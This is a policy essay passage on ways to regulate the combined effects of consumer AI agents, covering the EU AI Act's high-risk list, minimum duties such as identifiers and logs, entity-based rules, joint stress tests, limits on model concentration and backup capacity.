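Nobody can apply an aggregation rule to AI agents without knowing how many there are and what they are allowed to do, but the EU's low-risk tiers don't require anyone to report either. Four other proposals would each fill part of the gap: revising the list of high-risk uses, giving every agent a few basic duties, regulating companies instead of products, and making one body responsible for the combined effects of all agents.

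### Revising the list of high-risk uses

*Article 7*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Commission add a use to the AI Act's high-risk list without new legislation, but only on two conditions. The systems must be intended for one of the eight areas already on the list, and they must pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that from systems already listed.

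To judge the second condition, the Commission has to consider eleven criteria, including how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it, how widely people use it or are likely to, and whether those affected can opt out. A provider choosing a tier for its agent considers almost none of these. Autonomy and scale therefore count under the Act only when the Commission decides whether a whole category of use belongs on the list.

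Software that steers home appliances could probably be added in this way, because critical infrastructure is one of the eight areas and a blackout endangers health and safety. Grocery-shopping software would be harder to add, because none of the areas clearly covers food shopping. The Parliament and the Council would have to pass an amendment to add a new area.

Adding a use to the list would probably take about two years. The Commission's first yearly review took a year, from the start of consultations with member states in May 2025 to publication in May 2026. Drafting a change might take another six months. Under the European Union's July amendments, the Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three, which would bring the total to 21 to 24 months. The earliest possible date is also uncertain, because Article 7 applies only from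 2 December 2027, although another article gave the Commission the power to amend the list from August 2024.

Adding a new area to the Act could take much longer. According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, the Commission must report by 2 August 2028 on whether the Act needs one, though it may propose changes earlier. If it waited until then, the new area would exist by spring 2029 at the pace of the 2026 amendments, which took eight months from proposal to law, or by late 2031 at the pace of the original Act. Providers would then need time to comply.

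Judging by its first review, the Commission is likely to be cautious. Around 20% of the 547 people and organisations that responded to its consultation suggested additions to the high-risk list, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Several wanted critical infrastructure to include systems that keep a service reliable, not just safety components. The Commission proposed no change to the list and promised to monitor the issue. Many member states reasonably thought it was too early to amend rules that nobody had yet applied.

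The European Commission also examined 3,791 incidents recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. The database it used draws mostly on news coverage, so it captures wrongful arrests much more reliably than gradual rises in food prices. The period examined ended before personal agents had millions of users, and the review does not discuss agents.

Critics can therefore object that the list will always be updated only after harm has occurred. The best reply is that legislators can act quickly when they want to. The same review identified a gap in the rules on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, and legislators added a ban to the 2026 amendments they were already negotiating. The ban took effect on 2 December. But those images had identifiable victims, and almost no one defended them. Quick action would be harder if useful shopping assistants caused a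 shortage, because the victims would be hard to identify and the assistants would have defenders.

### A minimum for every agent

Legislators could also give all agents a few duties without first deciding which agents are dangerous. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and colleagues, proposes shared technical systems that would make this easier. An agent could carry an identifier linking it to a responsible person or company. There could be common ways to report incidents and undo an agent's actions. Agents could also reach websites through their own channels, which would let a supermarket count their price checks separately from visits by people.

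At a minimum, the law might require an identifier, a log of actions, reports of serious incidents and a reliable way to stop the agent. Suppose a faulty update makes the grocery assistant order fifty loaves of bread for every household. Shops could see from the identifiers that all the strange orders came from one provider. The provider could then stop every copy and use the logs to find out whom to refund. These measures could end the problem in an hour instead of a day, though they wouldn't prevent the fault.

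Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose autonomy certificates, which would limit an agent's autonomy in advance. An outside body would certify the highest of their five levels at which an agent may run, given its model, tools and operating environment. A grocery assistant certified for level 4 would have to ask before paying, and its provider could not remove the payment button without a new certificate. This would catch some of the drift that a test based on purpose misses. However, certifying every household agent would require many reviewers and bring back much of the burden of a higher class, so certificates make more sense for agents that can move money or control equipment.

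In January 2026, Singapore published a voluntary framework for agentic AI. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's permissions before deploying it, keep people accountable for what it does, and tell users about their own responsibilities. The EU Act also provides for voluntary codes for systems below the high-risk tier, and the Commission must evaluate those codes by August 2028.

Voluntary logs can hurt the company that keeps them. Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring produces evidence that a company knew about a problem, while a company that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance. Requiring every company to keep logs would remove that advantage.

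Reed and colleagues also suggest that an AI system should perform at least as well as a person in the same situation. Britain already applies a similar test to driverless cars, which must be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is a sensible minimum for one assistant, but it does little about crowding. In the road experiment, people spread themselves across two routes partly because they had different habits. Ten million assistants could each shop as carefully as a good human shopper and still lack that variety.

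### Checking low-risk agents cheaply

Someone would have to check that providers meet even a short list of duties. Inspecting every provider in full would defeat the purpose of a light tier, but Black and Baldwin describe cheaper methods that regulators already use on low-risk sites. In sampling, inspectors visit a few sites and use what they find as a guide to the rest. In a themed inspection, they check one issue across many firms. With proxy measures, regulators avoid visits altogether, for example by testing a river downstream to see what farms have released into it.

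In a workshop run by Black and Baldwin, environmental regulators tried out these ideas on septic tanks, of which Ireland alone had more than 300,000. Most owners knew little about their tanks and rarely thought about them. The regulators rejected routine inspections as too expensive. They considered occasional random checks, self-certification by owners, and working with manufacturers on better designs. They also thought water samples could show where to look more closely.

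Most of this would transfer well to household agents. Like the river sample, a supermarket's count of requests could show a rising total without anyone examining a household's assistant. A themed inspection could test one feature, such as the weekly spending cap, at every provider in the same month. Working with the few companies that supply the models would be like working with the tank makers.

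Random sampling can also be surprisingly cheap. Suppose agents take 50 million actions a day and a fault spoils one in every 1,000. An inspector who examined 3,000 randomly chosen actions would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one, since

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The sample would not need to grow if the number of actions rose to 500 million. But if the fault affected one action in a million, the same sample would find it only 0.3% of the time. Sampling would also give no warning of a fault that lies dormant for years and then affects every copy at once.

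Incident reports can fail in a different way, by missing harm that has many small causes. Black and Baldwin observe that complaints are useful when the water has turned purple but largely useless for diffuse pollution. A provider might report an order that put a customer with a nut allergy in hospital, but it would have no reason to report a general rise in prices that its own agents had contributed to only slightly.

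The evidence for these methods is encouraging but thin. Black and Baldwin cite a US environmental programme that combined self-certification with targeted and random inspections and improved compliance in several states. According to LSE, the London university where Black and Baldwin were law professors, agencies in Britain and Ireland adopted their framework, which Ireland used to develop a national inspection plan for septic tanks. LSE is reporting on its own research, however, and its account doesn't measure whether rivers got cleaner. Themed inspections have also gone wrong at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, where inspectors felt unable to use their judgement about dangers that were not on that year's list of topics.

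Privacy is the most serious objection to minimum duties for all agents, because a log of a household's shopping can reveal illnesses, religion and debts. Providers could keep the logs themselves, delete them after a few months and send regulators only totals, unless an investigation required more. Small providers would face some cost, which the companies that rent them models could reduce by supplying standard logging tools.

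### Regulating the company

A rule aimed at products gives companies a reason to change how they define those products. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues that rules for the most advanced AI should instead depend on characteristics of the developer, such as how much it spends on AI research. A company could not escape such a rule by splitting an agent in two or renaming a model. The rule could also cover agents that a developer runs only for its own tests.

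California's frontier AI law already mixes the two approaches. A model's training determines whether the law applies, but the heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Financial regulators have much longer experience of supervising companies. British financial firms need authorisation before they offer most services, and senior managers are personally responsible for some failures. Since 2025 the Treasury has also been able to designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the financial system's stability or confidence in it. The supplier must then assess itself every year, test its response to simulated disruptions and undergo an annual review. Reed and colleagues expect all the major suppliers of AI models to become candidates for designation once banks depend on them.

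The test for designation lets the Treasury consider a supplier's services "taken together" and so add up many minor services from one company. The AI Act's test for an agent's tier doesn't do this. But the Treasury's power covers only services to the financial sector, so a model supplier could be critical to banks and have no equivalent duties towards supermarkets.

The EU has moved a little in the same direction. Under its amendments, the AI Office can now demand explanations, inspect offices and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover when one corporate group provides both the model and the agent. These powers are strong, but the Office can use them only to enforce existing duties. For a low-tier shopping assistant, that mostly means checking that it tells people it is an AI.

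Reed and colleagues describe three difficulties. Foreign governments may object when another country regulates their companies, a supplier that serves many sectors and countries could face contradictory rules, and regulators may lack the expertise to understand what companies tell them. Reed and colleagues suggest that the law might require the large AI providers to analyse the risks themselves, since they employ most of the experts. Microsoft, one of these providers, funded the research. That doesn't make the suggestion wrong, but a company has a conflict of interest when it judges whether too many people depend on it.

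The crisis of 2008 showed bank regulators that supervising every company well does not amount to supervising the connections between them. A size threshold would also miss a hundred small providers whose agents all follow the same price feed. Company rules are probably best at making somebody responsible for shared faults in a widely used model, and other measures would have to deal with other risks.

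### Watching the whole

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules for individual models or systems will probably miss risks that arise when people deploy agents in the real world, and that occasional checks are not enough to oversee those agents. The obvious alternative is for an authority to monitor all the agents in a sector together. Financial regulators began doing something similar for banks after the 2008 crisis, but Reed and colleagues point out that the regulators' tools focus on human failures, not on the effects of agents reacting to one another.

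Stress tests could help fill that gap, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee has recommended AI-specific ones for British finance. In a stress test, a regulator describes a hypothetical shock and asks firms to work out how it would affect them. For shopping assistants, the shock might be a false report that rice is running out. Each provider would run copies of its assistant in a simulated market, and the regulator would measure how many further orders each early order triggered.

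Suppose there are ten providers (the figures are invented). In a test of one provider's assistants alone, each early order leads to 0.4 more, so the buying soon dies down. In a joint test, each early order also leads to 0.07 more among the customers of each of the other nine. The total is

0.4 + 9 × 0.07 = 1.03,

which is above 1, so the buying can continue until the shelves are empty. All ten providers would pass their own tests, and only somebody who ran the assistants together could discover the problem.

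Simulated shoppers may not behave like real ones, and a regulator can test only the shocks it thinks of. The results would still help compare designs. If the same test gave a total of 0.6 when providers added a random delay to each order, that would be a good reason to add the delay, even if neither figure was exact.

The authority could also limit concentration. International banking rules generally stop a bank from lending more than a quarter of its core capital to a single borrower. A similar rule might cap any one model's share of household agents at 25%. To see what this might achieve, take ten million agents that make 100 harmful errors a day on average, with a correlation of 0.01 between agents on the same model.

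| Arrangement | Standard deviation of daily errors |
|---|---|
| One model for everyone | About 3,200 |
| Four equal models whose errors are unrelated | About 1,600 |
| Four equal models, with a correlation of 0.005 between agents on different ones | About 2,500 |

The cap halves the spread if the models fail independently, but reduces it by only about a fifth if they share some of their faults. Models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so the last row is probably closer to the truth. The cap would also push some households onto a worse model, which is a serious drawback for a modest gain. It would be wiser to measure the correlations before imposing a cap.

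Continuous monitoring may be more practical. Reed and colleagues want supervisors to watch agents as they run instead of reviewing reports afterwards, and think this is possible only with automation. The Mills Review, written for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, recommended that the regulator develop its own AI agents to supervise firms and look for patterns across them. But if the supervisor's agents run on the same model as the agents they watch, a shared fault could make them miss the errors they are meant to find. An alarm that goes off when the number of orders doubles would be cruder but would not fail in that way.

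It is less clear who should do this work. A financial regulator already knows its firms and has the power to demand their data. No one is in a similar position for household agents, whose effects are spread across food, energy, transport and savings. The AI Office could keep the figures on shared models, while sector authorities watched for strain on shops or power grids. They would have to exchange information routinely and might need legal permission to do so, since Black and Baldwin found that confidentiality and data protection rules can stop regulators from sharing what they know.

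### Resilience

All these measures depend on somebody noticing a danger in time. Resilience reduces the damage when nobody does, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan consider it the most neglected defence. A supermarket that still has tills and a telephone line can sell food when the assistants fail, whether the cause is a bad update, a cyberattack or something no one imagined. Resilience is also the only one of these remedies aimed directly at dependence.

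Governments could require large shops to keep some way of ordering without an agent, and banks to keep enough staff to handle a surge of disputed payments. They could also hold regular exercises, like those that critical suppliers to British finance must carry out, because a backup that nobody uses may not work. At Three Mile Island, a second valve could have stopped the leak, but the operators didn't know they needed to close it.

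Spare capacity costs money every year and may never be needed. Suppose keeping the tills and telephone lines costs €5 per household a year, and a three-day failure without them would cost each household €40. The backup pays for itself only if such a failure happens at least once every eight years. On those figures, a shop could reasonably decide to close its tills.

But some people would suffer more than the average, such as someone housebound who depends on deliveries. The shop also ignores part of the benefit, because its tills would help its competitors' customers if their assistants failed too. Both are reasons for a public rule, though not for keeping every old method everywhere. One shop with working tills in each neighbourhood might be enough.

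### Matching remedies to failures

No single measure covers both misclassification and all the ways small risks accumulate. The least burdensome useful combination is probably a short list of duties for all agents, regular counts of what they do, and working alternatives for essential services. Stricter measures could then depend on those counts.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses best | What it tends to miss |
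|---|---|---|
| Higher class | One product with a fault that closer scrutiny would reveal | Many sound products acting together |
| Revised list of uses | A whole use that legislators rated too low | Harm outside the eight areas, or not yet noticed |
| Aggregation rule | Small harms that add up towards a known limit | Dependence, and anything nobody counts |
| Identifiers, logs and a way to stop agents | A shared fault that has already appeared | Harm from agents that work as intended |
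| Autonomy certificates | Drift in one agent | Crowding among certified agents |
| Sampling and themed inspections | Common faults and rising totals | Rare faults that affect every copy at once |
| Duties on companies | Faults in a widely used model, and products split to avoid rules | Effects spread across many small companies |
| Joint stress tests | Agents that provoke one another | Shocks that nobody thought to test |
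| Limits on concentration | Failure of many agents through one model | Mistakes that different models share |
| Resilience | Dependence, and failures with an unexpected cause | Slow losses that never interrupt a service |
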